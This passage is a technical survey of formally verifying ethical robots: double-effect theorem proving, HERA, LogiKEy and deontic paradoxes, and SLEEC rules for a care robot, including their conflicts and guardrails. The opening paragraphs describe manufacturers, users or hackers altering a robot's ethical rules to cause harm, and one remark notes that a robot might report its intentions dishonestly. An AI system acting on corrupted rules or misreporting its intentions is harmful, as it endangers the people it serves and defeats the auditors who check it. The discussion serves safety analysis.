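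In the final version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe three ways this could happen. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose harmful settings, or hackers could change the rules, possibly in a whole fleet of driverless cars. They consider hacking the most serious risk. They argue that ethical robots are especially vulnerable to it because a few rules control so much of their behaviour.

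Winfield changed his mind between the two versions, as he acknowledged in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). In an earlier blog post, *The dark side of ethical robots*, he wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks and suggested that robots could confirm their ethical rules with a secure server. By 2018 he and Vanderelst had "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots, because determined hackers could steal the keys. It is also unclear what a robot should do if the server rejects its rules. The 2016 paper proposed disabling the robot, which could be dangerous on a motorway. The 2018 paper proposed disabling only the ethical rules, so the robot would no longer rescue anyone.

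Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) reply in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that people can also corrupt machines without ethical reasoning, and that such reasoning might even make machines more resilient. They agree, though, that if it made machines especially vulnerable, this would weigh heavily against building ethical machines. Driverless cars have to predict where pedestrians will walk simply to avoid hitting them, so removing the ethical rules would not remove the knowledge that an attacker could misuse. The objection is stronger for companion robots, which need to know much more about a person's wishes and weaknesses to be helpful than to be safe. Even then, it is mainly a reason for caution about selling such robots, and Winfield has continued to defend research on them. He co-wrote *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019),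 which argues that there is considerable value in studying machines that make moral decisions.

Formal verification offers some protection. A separate ethical layer gives hackers an obvious target, but it is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly and to compare the copy in each robot with the certified original. As with the aircraft's reversed ranking, though, a model checker would detect harmful rules only if somebody had written the properties independently of them. A certificate should therefore identify the exact software version and who wrote the properties, and any change to the ethical rules should require a new check. For the NAO with three tasks, a new check would take about nine days on the desktop computer the researchers used.

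## Proving that a robot's action satisfies the doctrine of double effect

The rescue robots chose their actions by comparing predicted results. The version on the grid added up the danger to every human, so it would push one person in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing two others. Many people think such a push is wrong but would accept diverting the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of two. The doctrine of double effect, a principle of moral philosophy, distinguishes these cases by how the harm comes about and what the agent intends. Since 2017, logicians have had a version that a theorem prover can check.

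### The doctrine

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. In later versions, an action with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if it meets four conditions:

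- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

Suppose one pilot bombs a weapons factory and another bombs a town to break the enemy's morale, and both expect to kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine may permit the attack on the factory, because the pilot's plan would work just as well if every civilian escaped. It forbids the attack on the town, which works only if civilians die.

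In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) argued that earlier implementations of the doctrine could not properly represent beliefs and intentions. They chose this doctrine partly because it is central to many legal systems. They also cited experiments in which people's choices in moral dilemmas agreed with it, whatever their ethical background.

### A logic with beliefs, intentions and obligations

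Their logic is the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends the event calculus, which describes how events start and end states of the world, with operators for what agents think and ought to do:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\phi)$ | At time *t*, agent *a* believes φ |
| $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\phi)$ | At time *t*, agent *a* knows φ |
| $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\phi)$ | At time *t*, agent *a* intends φ |
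| $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\chi)$ | At time *t*, agent *a* ought to see to χ if the situation is σ |

Beliefs and intentions need special operators because ordinary logic lets a reasoner swap two names for the same thing. Suppose a robot knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, it would follow that the robot knows Moe is the killer, even if it doesn't know who owns the knife. The same mistake with intentions would be worse, because a robot that intended to stop the trolley could be counted as intending everything that stopping it involves.

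Let Γ be everything the robot has been told about the world, α the action, and μ a function that gives each effect a utility, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The symbol ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

**F1.** The robot's knowledge does not prove that the action is forbidden:

$$\Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg \mathit{happens}(\mathit{action}(a,\alpha),t))$$

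**F2.** Up to some time horizon *H*, the states that the action starts ($\alpha_I$), minus the states that it ends ($\alpha_T$), have a total utility above a threshold γ:

$$\Gamma \vdash \sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

**F3.** The robot intends at least one good effect *g*, and its knowledge does not prove that it intends any bad effect *b*:

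$$\Gamma \vdash \mathbf{I}(a,t,\mathit{Holds}(g,y)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Gamma \nvdash \mathbf{I}(a,t,\mathit{Holds}(b,y))$$

**F4.** No bad effect is a means (▷) to a good one:

$$\Gamma \vdash \neg\rhd\big(\mathit{Holds}(b,t_1),\mathit{Holds}(g,t_2)\big)$$

To test whether a harm is a means to the good effect, the program deletes every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in the harm. If the good effect then doesn't happen, the harm was a means.

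The paper also lists a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the program because it requires reasoning about how things might have been, which is hard to automate.

Two of the printed formulas contain mistakes. F1 has an extra negation sign, so as printed it allows an action only if the robot cannot prove that the action is permitted. The formula for ▷ keeps the formulas it should delete. The text explains both correctly, but a certifier would have to check whether the software follows the explanations or the printed formulas.

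### The switch and the push

In both test cases, a trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot move in time. In one case, the robot can switch the trolley to a side track where P3 is standing, and in the other it can push P3 in front of the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Two people die if the robot does nothing and one dies if it acts, so acting raises total utility by 1, which is above the threshold.

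The programmers told the robot that it ought to save P1 and P2. A rule of the calculus turns an obligation that an agent has, and believes it has, into an intention, so the robot intends to save them. Nothing in its knowledge proves that it intends P3's death. Both actions therefore satisfy F1 to F3 and differ only on F4. If the program deletes everything about P3 from the switch case, the trolley still goes down the side track and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is a side effect. If it deletes P3 from the push case, nothing stops the trolley, so the push fails F4.

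| Step | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the scenario | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 s, satisfied | 0.055 s, violated |

Checking F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, bringing the total to a little over four seconds. That is slow for a vehicle, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in the two and a half seconds that the switch case needed.

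The prover established that switching meets the four conditions and pushing does not, given about 40 formulas that people wrote. Most versions of the doctrine also require looking for a less harmful way to achieve the same good, but the four conditions do not. If there were a third track with nobody on it, switching the trolley towards P3 would still pass F1 to F4, because the program never compares the action with its alternatives. The omitted fifth condition might have ruled this out, but a simpler remedy would be to reject any action if another available action does at least as much good with less harm.

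The test for means can also be too strict. Suppose a care robot pulls a resident out of a burning room and bruises her arm. Deleting every formula about the resident removes her rescue as well as her bruise, so the program would treat the bruise as a means to the rescue and forbid the action. In care work, the harm and the benefit usually involve the same person, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when the two involve the same objects.

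### Acting only with a proof

Formalising the doctrine is part of a larger programme. Bringsjord has argued since 2006 that a robot should act only if it can prove the action is permissible, and should be able to explain the proof in ordinary language. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* reports that his group has also used the calculus for virtue ethics and for akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement.

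Bringsjord wants this reasoning built into the robot's operating system. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describe his example of a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to respond to an attack with violence. The robot has one module for self-defence and another for managing detainees. Each could be fine by itself, but the self-defence module might recommend hitting a prisoner whom the robot must not harm. Bringsjord concludes that the software underneath both modules must be able to predict such conflicts.

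This is a good argument against putting a little ethics into each module, but a weaker one against a separate ethical layer like the NAO's, which also receives every proposed task as long as no module can reach the motors without going through it. Putting the check in the operating system would make it harder for a badly written module to bypass.

For a robot that isn't built on logic, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding a layer that tests its actions against the doctrine. The robot then has to expose at least its intentions and prohibitions.

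### HERA: several principles, one causal model

The HERA project (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") describes a situation once and checks several moral principles against that description, whereas Bringsjord's group proves theorems about one principle at a time. HERA's core is a model checker, according to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that HERA's principles include utilitarian calculation, double effect and the Pareto principle from economics.

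A HERA model lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and their utilities, and the mechanisms that connect them. HERA tests whether a harm caused a benefit by removing only the harm, leaving the person in the model, and checking whether the benefit still occurs. The bruised resident would still have been rescued without the bruise, so HERA correctly classifies the bruise as a side effect.

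Dennis and Fisher used HERA's method for the smart home that failed to evacuate its occupants. There is a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights, tell people to leave, do both or do neither, and people can find their way out only if the lights are on. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a utility of 10. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, give the conditions for the utilitarian and Kantian principles, and a similar model in which the residents' safety is the goal. Applied to turning on the lights and evacuating, the principles give these results:

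| Principle | The action is permissible if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No other option has a higher total utility | Permitted, with 9 against 0 or −1 |
| Kantian | It treats everyone it uses as a means as an end too | Permitted, since it aims at the residents' safety |
| Double effect | Among other conditions, no harm is a means to a good | Forbidden, since the lights are a means to safety |

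According to Dennis and Fisher, turning on the lights fails the doctrine of double effect because it violates the condition about means. In the published model, it also violates the condition about intentions, because the model lists "lights on", which has negative utility, as an intended effect.

The developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. People need the lights on to escape, but they don't need the house to use electricity, so the electricity use becomes a side effect. This is sensible, but it means an engineer can reverse a moral verdict by moving a −1 elsewhere in the model.

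The push case shows that this can also make a model too lenient. P3's body would stop the trolley even if P3 survived. If the model gives a negative utility only to his death, HERA does not classify the death as a means to saving the others, so this objection to the push disappears. If the model also counts being hit by the trolley as a harm, HERA forbids the push. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that people have to build these causal models in advance and that the robot cannot revise them when circumstances change.

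### LogiKEy and Chisholm's paradox

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework in which engineers who are unsure which logic to use can compare several. It has three layers, from bottom to top: a logic of obligation, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and an application. All three are written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of an argument by computer. One of the logics takes only about 30 lines of code. A problem in an application can lead the engineer to change the theory, or even the logic.

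The choice of logic matters because the best-known one, standard deontic logic, breaks down when somebody has already done something wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found the problem in the 1960s. Benzmüller and colleagues illustrate it with European data protection law, which applies equally to a care robot with a camera. Let *l* mean that the robot recorded a resident lawfully, and *e* that it erases the recording:

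1. The robot ought to record lawfully: $\mathbf{O}\,l$
2. It ought to be that if the recording is lawful, the robot keeps it, as the contract with the home requires: $\mathbf{O}(l \rightarrow \neg e)$
3. If the recording is unlawful, the robot ought to erase it: $\neg l \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,e$
4. The recording is unlawful, because the resident never consented: $\neg l$

These four statements are consistent in ordinary language, but they contradict each other in standard deontic logic. One of its axioms turns $\mathbf{O}(p \rightarrow q)$ into $\mathbf{O}\,p \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,q$. With statements 1 and 2, this gives $\mathbf{O}\,\neg e$, so the robot ought to keep the recording. Statements 3 and 4 give $\mathbf{O}\,e$, so the robot ought to erase it. Another axiom rules out having both obligations.

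In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. When Benzmüller and colleagues entered the example in Isabelle/HOL, the software found the contradiction within milliseconds and also proved that there is an obligation to kill a person called Mary. A robot that acts on whatever it can prove would be most dangerous just after it first breaks a rule, because the resulting contradiction would let it prove an obligation to do anything.

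Rewriting statement 2 or statement 3 doesn't help much, because it removes the contradiction but makes a rule that was supposed to add something redundant. If statement 2 becomes $l \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\neg e$, it follows from statement 4, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If statement 3 becomes $\mathbf{O}(\neg l \rightarrow e)$, it follows from statement 1 for a similar reason.

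A better solution is to use conditional obligations. In a dyadic deontic logic, $\mathbf{O}(p/q)$ means that *p* is true in the best of the situations in which *q* is true. The rules become $\mathbf{O}(l/\top)$, $\mathbf{O}(\neg e/l)$ and $\mathbf{O}(e/\neg l)$, where ⊤ means "in any case". One ranking of the possible situations satisfies all of them:

| Rank | Recording | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
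| Best | Lawful | Keeps it |
| Middle | Unlawful | Erases it |
| Worst | Lawful | Erases it |
| Worst | Unlawful | Keeps it |

Using system E, a logic with conditional obligations, Isabelle/HOL found a situation in which all the rules hold and Mary is safe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's obligation operator is also conditional, and they report that it avoids the standard contradictions.

A programmer could still have the robot look up the wrong obligation. In system E, "the robot ought to keep the recording" remains true when no condition is attached, because the robot keeps the recording in the best situation overall. The program must therefore look up what the robot ought to do given that the recording is unlawful, since following the unconditional obligation would mean keeping an illegal video of a resident.

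LogiKEy can also check moral arguments. Researchers have used it to verify the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. The software helped them find and repair minor gaps. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) applies the same proof assistant to a version of Kant's ethics. Critics can still reject a verified argument's conclusion, but they have to reject a premise to do so, and the verification shows exactly what the premises are.

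### When the prover finds nothing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord build on first-order logic, which is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

This is awkward for the doctrine, because F1 and part of F3 require that no proof exists. In practice, the robot has to stop searching after, say, two seconds. If it then assumes that the action isn't forbidden, a robot with a slower processor will permit more actions. If it refuses to act instead, it may stand still while a resident walks into a lift shaft.

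F1 also allows any action that nobody thought to prohibit. Bringsjord's general rule is safer in this respect because it requires a proof that the action is permitted, not just the absence of a proof that it is prohibited.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that software verification faces the same difficulty and copes with it, for example by reusing common patterns of proof. Benzmüller and colleagues add that many useful fragments of logic are decidable, including the basic form of system E, and that their experiments usually ran without trouble. One exception was a student's version of a logic of action, which needed infinitely many situations when the search tools could handle only finitely many. The most practical standard would require a decidable fragment for decisions the robot makes while running, with a stated time limit and a safe fallback action. Engineers could then use the more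 powerful logics at design time, when a prover can run for days.

### Where the utilities and intentions come from

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that somebody supplies the utilities. They suggest learning the utilities from data, but cite arguments that this can be very hard. The problem doesn't arise in the trolley cases because every death has the same utility. A care robot would have to compare a bruise with an hour's loneliness, and whether its action satisfied F2 would depend on that comparison.

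The formalisation also cannot handle uncertainty, which matters a great deal for a robot that can only guess whether a resident will fall. The same group's *Strength Factors*, also from 2017, proposes a system for reasoning with uncertainty.

Intentions are even harder to establish, because they do not follow from utilities. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but few sensible people intend to do it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Under the doctrine, only the other car acts permissibly, even though an observer would see no difference. A certifier therefore can't apply the doctrine to a robot whose internal workings are hidden, and asking the robot what it intends helps only if it answers honestly.

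For a planning program, the intention can be the goal its designers entered. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues found that users struggled to specify the goals of each action in HERA, so they had the software infer them. The software treats an effect as a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is on the system's general list of goals. This is practical, but it makes the condition on intentions very easy to satisfy, since no manufacturer will list harming residents as a goal.

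### Disagreement about the doctrine

Some consequentialists reject the doctrine because they deny that the difference between an intended harm and a foreseen one ever matters. Other philosophers accept the difference but think the doctrine applies it badly. One of their objections is the "problem of closeness", the same difficulty that HERA has with the push. Somebody who pushes P3 could say that they intended only to use his body as a brake, and that his death was an unfortunate side effect.

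Warren Quinn answered by looking at whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in the plan, rather than whether the harm itself is useful. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means is quite close to this, because it deletes the victim and not just the death. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others is a problem for Quinn's version, because he deliberately involves himself, yet most people admire him. Bringsjord's group later revised its formalisation to allow self-sacrifice.

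The evidence that people follow the doctrine is also open to objection. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people would say that this person intended the workman's death, but would not say so if the person had diverted the trolley to save five people, although the causal structure is the same. If judgements about intention depend on moral judgements, the doctrine can't explain those moral judgements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment in which people judged a dilemma differently when a robot made the decision, so even solid findings about human agents may not apply to machines.

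Philosophers don't agree on the switch case either. Judith Jarvis Thomson came to believe that a bystander should not switch the trolley, after defending the opposite view. It is also unclear how the case applies to self-driving cars. A bystander has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, but a car may have duties to its passengers, and pedestrians on a pavement have not accepted the risks of driving.

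Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that the doctrine of double effect is useful whichever moral theory is correct, because people will expect robots to decide dilemmas in human-like ways and to justify their decisions. This is a reasonable case for building the software, but it doesn't justify imposing the doctrine on manufacturers and residents who reject it.

### Obligations over time

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025, revised March 2026) add the temporal operators "always" and "eventually" to standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation. They write axioms for fairness and explainability, including that an ethical system is always fair and that a biased system is not ethical. They use Z3, an automated solver, to check a loan dataset and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS fails three of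 the five properties they set for it.

These failures say little about COMPAS, because the formulas don't match their descriptions. One property is supposed to forbid labelling people as likely reoffenders because of their race:

$$\forall i\;\neg\mathbf{P}\big(\eta(i) \rightarrow \sigma(i)\big)$$

Here **P** means "it is permitted that", η means that the defendant is African-American, and σ means that COMPAS predicts reoffending. In standard deontic logic, forbidding an "if–then" statement means requiring the "if" part to be true and the "then" part to be false. The formula therefore requires every defendant to be African-American and predicted not to reoffend. No court's records could satisfy it, however fair the software was. The property about defendants without prior offences has the same flaw. The remaining failed property effectively requires every defendant who is not African-American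 to reoffend, because the symbol that should mean "assessed" stands for the data column that records actual reoffending.

COMPAS may still be unfair. A better test would require COMPAS to make the same prediction for defendants who differ only in race. Priya and Rao use a formula of this kind for loans. It requires the same decision for applicants with similar finances.

The axioms also conflict. One makes any system with an added explanation tool ethical, and another makes every biased system unethical. A biased system with an explanation tool would therefore be both ethical and unethical, and Mary would be in danger again. Priya and Rao acknowledge that their method checks recorded decisions and not the model that made them, and that fairness has several incompatible definitions. They want the logic to support human judgement without replacing it.

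Others have continued in this direction. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, address the known difficulties of combining time with norms in a logic-programming system. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then use model checking. *Formal Raising* proposes ethical verification throughout an AI's development.

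The most useful example for standards may be *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), on research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. The researchers took rules from their university's ethics review, a data protection assessment and the EU's AI Act, and turned them into obligations and prohibitions that software can check. Because existing institutions had already set these rules, the researchers didn't have to choose between Kantian ethics and utilitarianism.

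### Whether a standard could require such a proof

A standard could try to stay neutral by letting each manufacturer declare a moral principle and prove that its robot follows it. Customers could then read the principle, and auditors could catch software that departs from it. But a manufacturer could declare a principle that suits its product, just as a company following IEEE 7000 can rank its values in whatever order suits it.

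Alternatively, the standard could require every action to be permissible under several theories, which HERA makes fairly easy to check. This requirement fails in emergencies. In the switch case, a utilitarian forbids doing nothing, because one more person would die, and a strict opponent of killing forbids pulling the switch, so the robot would have no permissible option. Requiring only that most of the theories permit an action would avoid the deadlock, but the committee would then have to choose which theories to count.

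Standardising particular rules and cases seems more promising. People with very different theories can agree that a care robot must not injure one resident to help another, must evacuate a burning house even if this uses electricity, and must erase recordings it should never have made. A committee can defend these moral commitments without saying why they are true. A manufacturer could use double effect, a ranking like the aircraft's or any other method, as long as it proved that the robot gives the agreed answers. The standard could also require the rules to stay consistent after the robot breaks one, a purely logical property that every moral theory needs.

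Reasonable people would still disagree about some cases, including the switch. For these, the standard could require the manufacturer to publish what its robot does and who decided that, and to have the robot hand the decision to a human whenever there is time.

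## A care robot checked against social, legal and ethical rules

People who disagree about moral theories can still agree on particular rules for a care robot, but somebody has to derive those rules from general principles such as respect for autonomy. Researchers in York, Toronto and Montréal have developed a method for deriving them as SLEEC rules, which are timed, machine-readable statements of social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements. These rules govern how a system responds to particular situations but don't set its overall goals, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026).

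Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

1. Specify what the robot can perceive and do.
2. Derive rules together with stakeholders, such as users, lawyers, ethicists and engineers.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the robot's design obeys them.

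If the team can't complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones, the project stops.

The example throughout is the robot from ALMI, a research project on assisted living. It is a TIAGo, a wheeled robot up to 140 cm tall with an arm that can lift 3 kg. It helps a person with mild physical and cognitive impairments to cook. According to the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, the robot gives spoken instructions, fetches ingredients and reminds the user where to find things it can't reach. It also watches for falls and fires.

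### From principles to rules

Calinescu and colleagues start from UNESCO and OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and standards from several bodies, including BS 8611 and IEEE 7000. They report that knowing these documents led them to add one capability, a check on whether the user assents to a call for help. But they don't say which document suggested it, and they trace none of their rules to a particular clause. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the paper whether the rules cover, say, every hazard in BS 8611. A manufacturer could easily fix this by writing the clause number next to each rule.

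In stage 1, the team lists two kinds of capability. Events happen at a particular moment, such as *HumanOnFloor* or *SmokeDetectorAlarm*. Measures are values the robot can look up when needed, such as *humanAssents*. The team chose the tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Some capabilities create ethical concerns and others address them. A camera that can detect a fall also threatens privacy, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell needs a way to get help.

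In stage 2, the stakeholders translate each principle into something the robot can act on. For autonomy, they chose "obtaining assent" as a proxy and linked it to *humanAssents*. Researchers including Townsend and Calinescu had earlier described this as an iterative process, which starts with simple rules and adds exceptions as conflicts appear. A finished rule looks like this:

```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
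    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

The robot has to announce a meal within ten minutes unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. Rules can have several exceptions. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) calls them defeaters and gives the example of a robot that helps people dress. If the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them within a minute. It refuses if the user is underdressed, but opens them after all if refusing would further upset a user who is already very distressed. The last exception that applies determines what the robot does. If that exception specifies no response, the whole rule lapses.

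### A fall followed by a fire

Two of ALMI's rules concern emergencies. With the name of the call shortened, they are:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes

R3  when HumanOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
    unless (not humanAssents)
    then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

R3 requires a call for help after a fall, but if the user doesn't assent, it forbids the call for four minutes. Each rule seems sensible by itself. Suppose a woman slips in the kitchen, tells the robot not to call anyone, and a pan starts to burn a minute later:

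| Minute | What happens | Smoke-alarm rule (R2) | Fall rule (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She falls and refuses help | Not yet active | Forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids it |
| 3 | The deadline passes | Broken if the robot hasn't called | Broken if it has |
| 4 | The ban ends | A minute too late | Allows a call |

Whatever the robot does, it breaks a rule. In general, if the alarm sounds $s$ minutes after the fall, the robot has no lawful moment to call when

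$$s + 2 \le 4$$

so the conflict arises for any alarm in the first two minutes. If the alarm sounds after three minutes, the robot can wait one more minute and then call.

These figures come from the printed table of rules. In the paper's text, the ban lasts three minutes, and the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. That window is too broad for either length of ban. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute would cause a conflict.

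Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Any length below two minutes would also work, provided the fall comes before the alarm. If the alarm comes first, the rules can still conflict. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and the robot spends 90 seconds checking whether the fire is real. The woman then falls on her way to the door and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to call, but the shortened ban lasts 60 seconds.

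Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition of a conflict covers this order of events too. In their example, a firefighting drone has to go home within a minute because its battery is low. It sounds its alarm 13 seconds later, and another rule then forbids it to go home for five minutes. By the same definition, ALMI's repaired rules still conflict. A robot that called for help as soon as it detected smoke would avoid this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait. The simplest fix would be to add a final exception to the fall rule, requiring a call if the smoke alarm is already on. The robot would still need the shorter ban, because it checks the exceptions when the fall happens and can't account for a later alarm.

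The shorter ban also affects falls that have nothing to do with fire. After one minute the rules no longer protect the woman's refusal, so the robot may call an ambulance while she is still catching her breath. The rule language requires every ban to have a time limit, and experts who tried the language raised this as one of its main restrictions.

### A person who cannot answer

The fall rule has another fault. A man who has fainted can't assent, so *not humanAssents* is true and the rule forbids the robot to call for help. The stakeholders wanted to protect people who refuse help, but their condition also covers people who can't speak.

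Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the rules never allow the robot to call emergency services for an unresponsive person. Strictly, the rules forbid the call only for the first four minutes. After that, the robot may call but has no duty to, and four minutes is a long time to wait if the person's heart has stopped.

The repaired rule deals with both faults:

```
R3' when HumanOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
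    unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
    then not CallHelp within 1 minute
```

The robot now has to call for help when a person is unresponsive. To recognise this, it needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a learned perception system to detect an answer. If that system mistakes a groan for an answer, the robot still won't call for help for the man.

The repair also assumes that anyone who responds is able to refuse. That is doubtful here because the robot is intended for people with cognitive impairments. Somebody with concussion may also say "leave me alone" without understanding what has happened. The stakeholders could add a measure for confusion, but the robot would then have to judge a person's mental capacity, which is difficult even for doctors.

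### What the two checking tools detect

The researchers use two tools in stage 3. One of them, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs. It translates them into a process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time. In this notation, an event called *tock* marks each unit of time. SLEEC-TK combines the two rules and uses a model checker to search for a state where nothing can happen, or where time passes but no action is possible. For the fall and the fire, this state would occur at minute 3, when the call is due but forbidden.

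LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules at once. It translates them into an extension of first-order logic and checks whether any sequence of events satisfies them all (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*). Stakeholders can also enter purposes, which the robot must be able to achieve, and concerns, which the rules should prevent.

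| Fault | Example | SLEEC-TK | LEGOS-SLEEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Call by minute 3, but don't call until minute 4 | Yes, between two rules | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Redundancy | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes" adds nothing if the robot must signal each request at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal | Only between two rules | Yes |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but its purpose is to stay for 30 minutes | No | Yes |
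| Insufficiency | The rules allow five minutes to report smoke, but stakeholders worry about any delay over two | No | Yes |

The curtain example involves three rules, so a tool that compares only pairs would miss it. But LEGOS-SLEEC doesn't check for conflicts in which no response is directly blocked, so there could still be some of this kind when it reports no conflicts.

The tools also differ in how they explain a fault. LEGOS-SLEEC highlights the clauses responsible, and for a gap in the rules it also shows a short sequence of events that the rules should have prevented. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor in which stakeholders can write rules, choose which faults to look for and read the diagnosis. The model checker behind SLEEC-TK reports a sequence of events that may be hard to read without training. Getir Yaman and colleagues' users asked for better explanations of what caused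 each conflict.

### From checked rules to a working robot

In stage 4, engineers connect each term in the rules to something in the robot, such as a fall detector for *HumanOnFloor*. They include examples of obeying and breaking the rules in the robot's training data. They also add guardrails, which monitor the robot's actions while it runs and block those that break a rule.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for the repaired fall rule, but the description doesn't match the rule. It says that the guardrail "prevents CallEmergencySupport unless humanAssents holds", except when something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. The differences matter:

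| After a fall | Original rule | Repaired rule | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes | May call |
| The user is awake and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute | No call until the user assents |
| The user is unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes | No call |
| The user refuses, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later | No way to obey both rules | Call between minutes 1 and 3 | May call |

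The guardrail leaves out *userResponsive*, so it would again prevent the robot from helping someone who has fainted. It also has no one-minute limit. Its priority for smoke alarms is a good idea and would resolve the conflict that remains when the alarm comes before the fall, but the printed rule doesn't include it. The description may be a loose summary of a correct component. But if engineers built the guardrail as described, they would undo a repair that the stakeholders had already approved.

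Stage 5 is meant to catch such mistakes. Engineers draw the robot's control software as a diagram in a language called RoboChart, and SLEEC-TK checks whether the design can break a rule. In the paper's example, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The tool finds this sequence:

| Minutes after the fall | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Detects the fall while fetching ingredients, and carries on |
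| 3 | Stops fetching |
| 5 | Finds that the user assents, and calls for help |

The call comes a minute late, although the user wanted the call and every component worked as designed. A tester who staged a fall while the robot was idle would have missed the fault. The check uses the original fall rule, but the design would also break the repaired rule, which has the same four-minute deadline.

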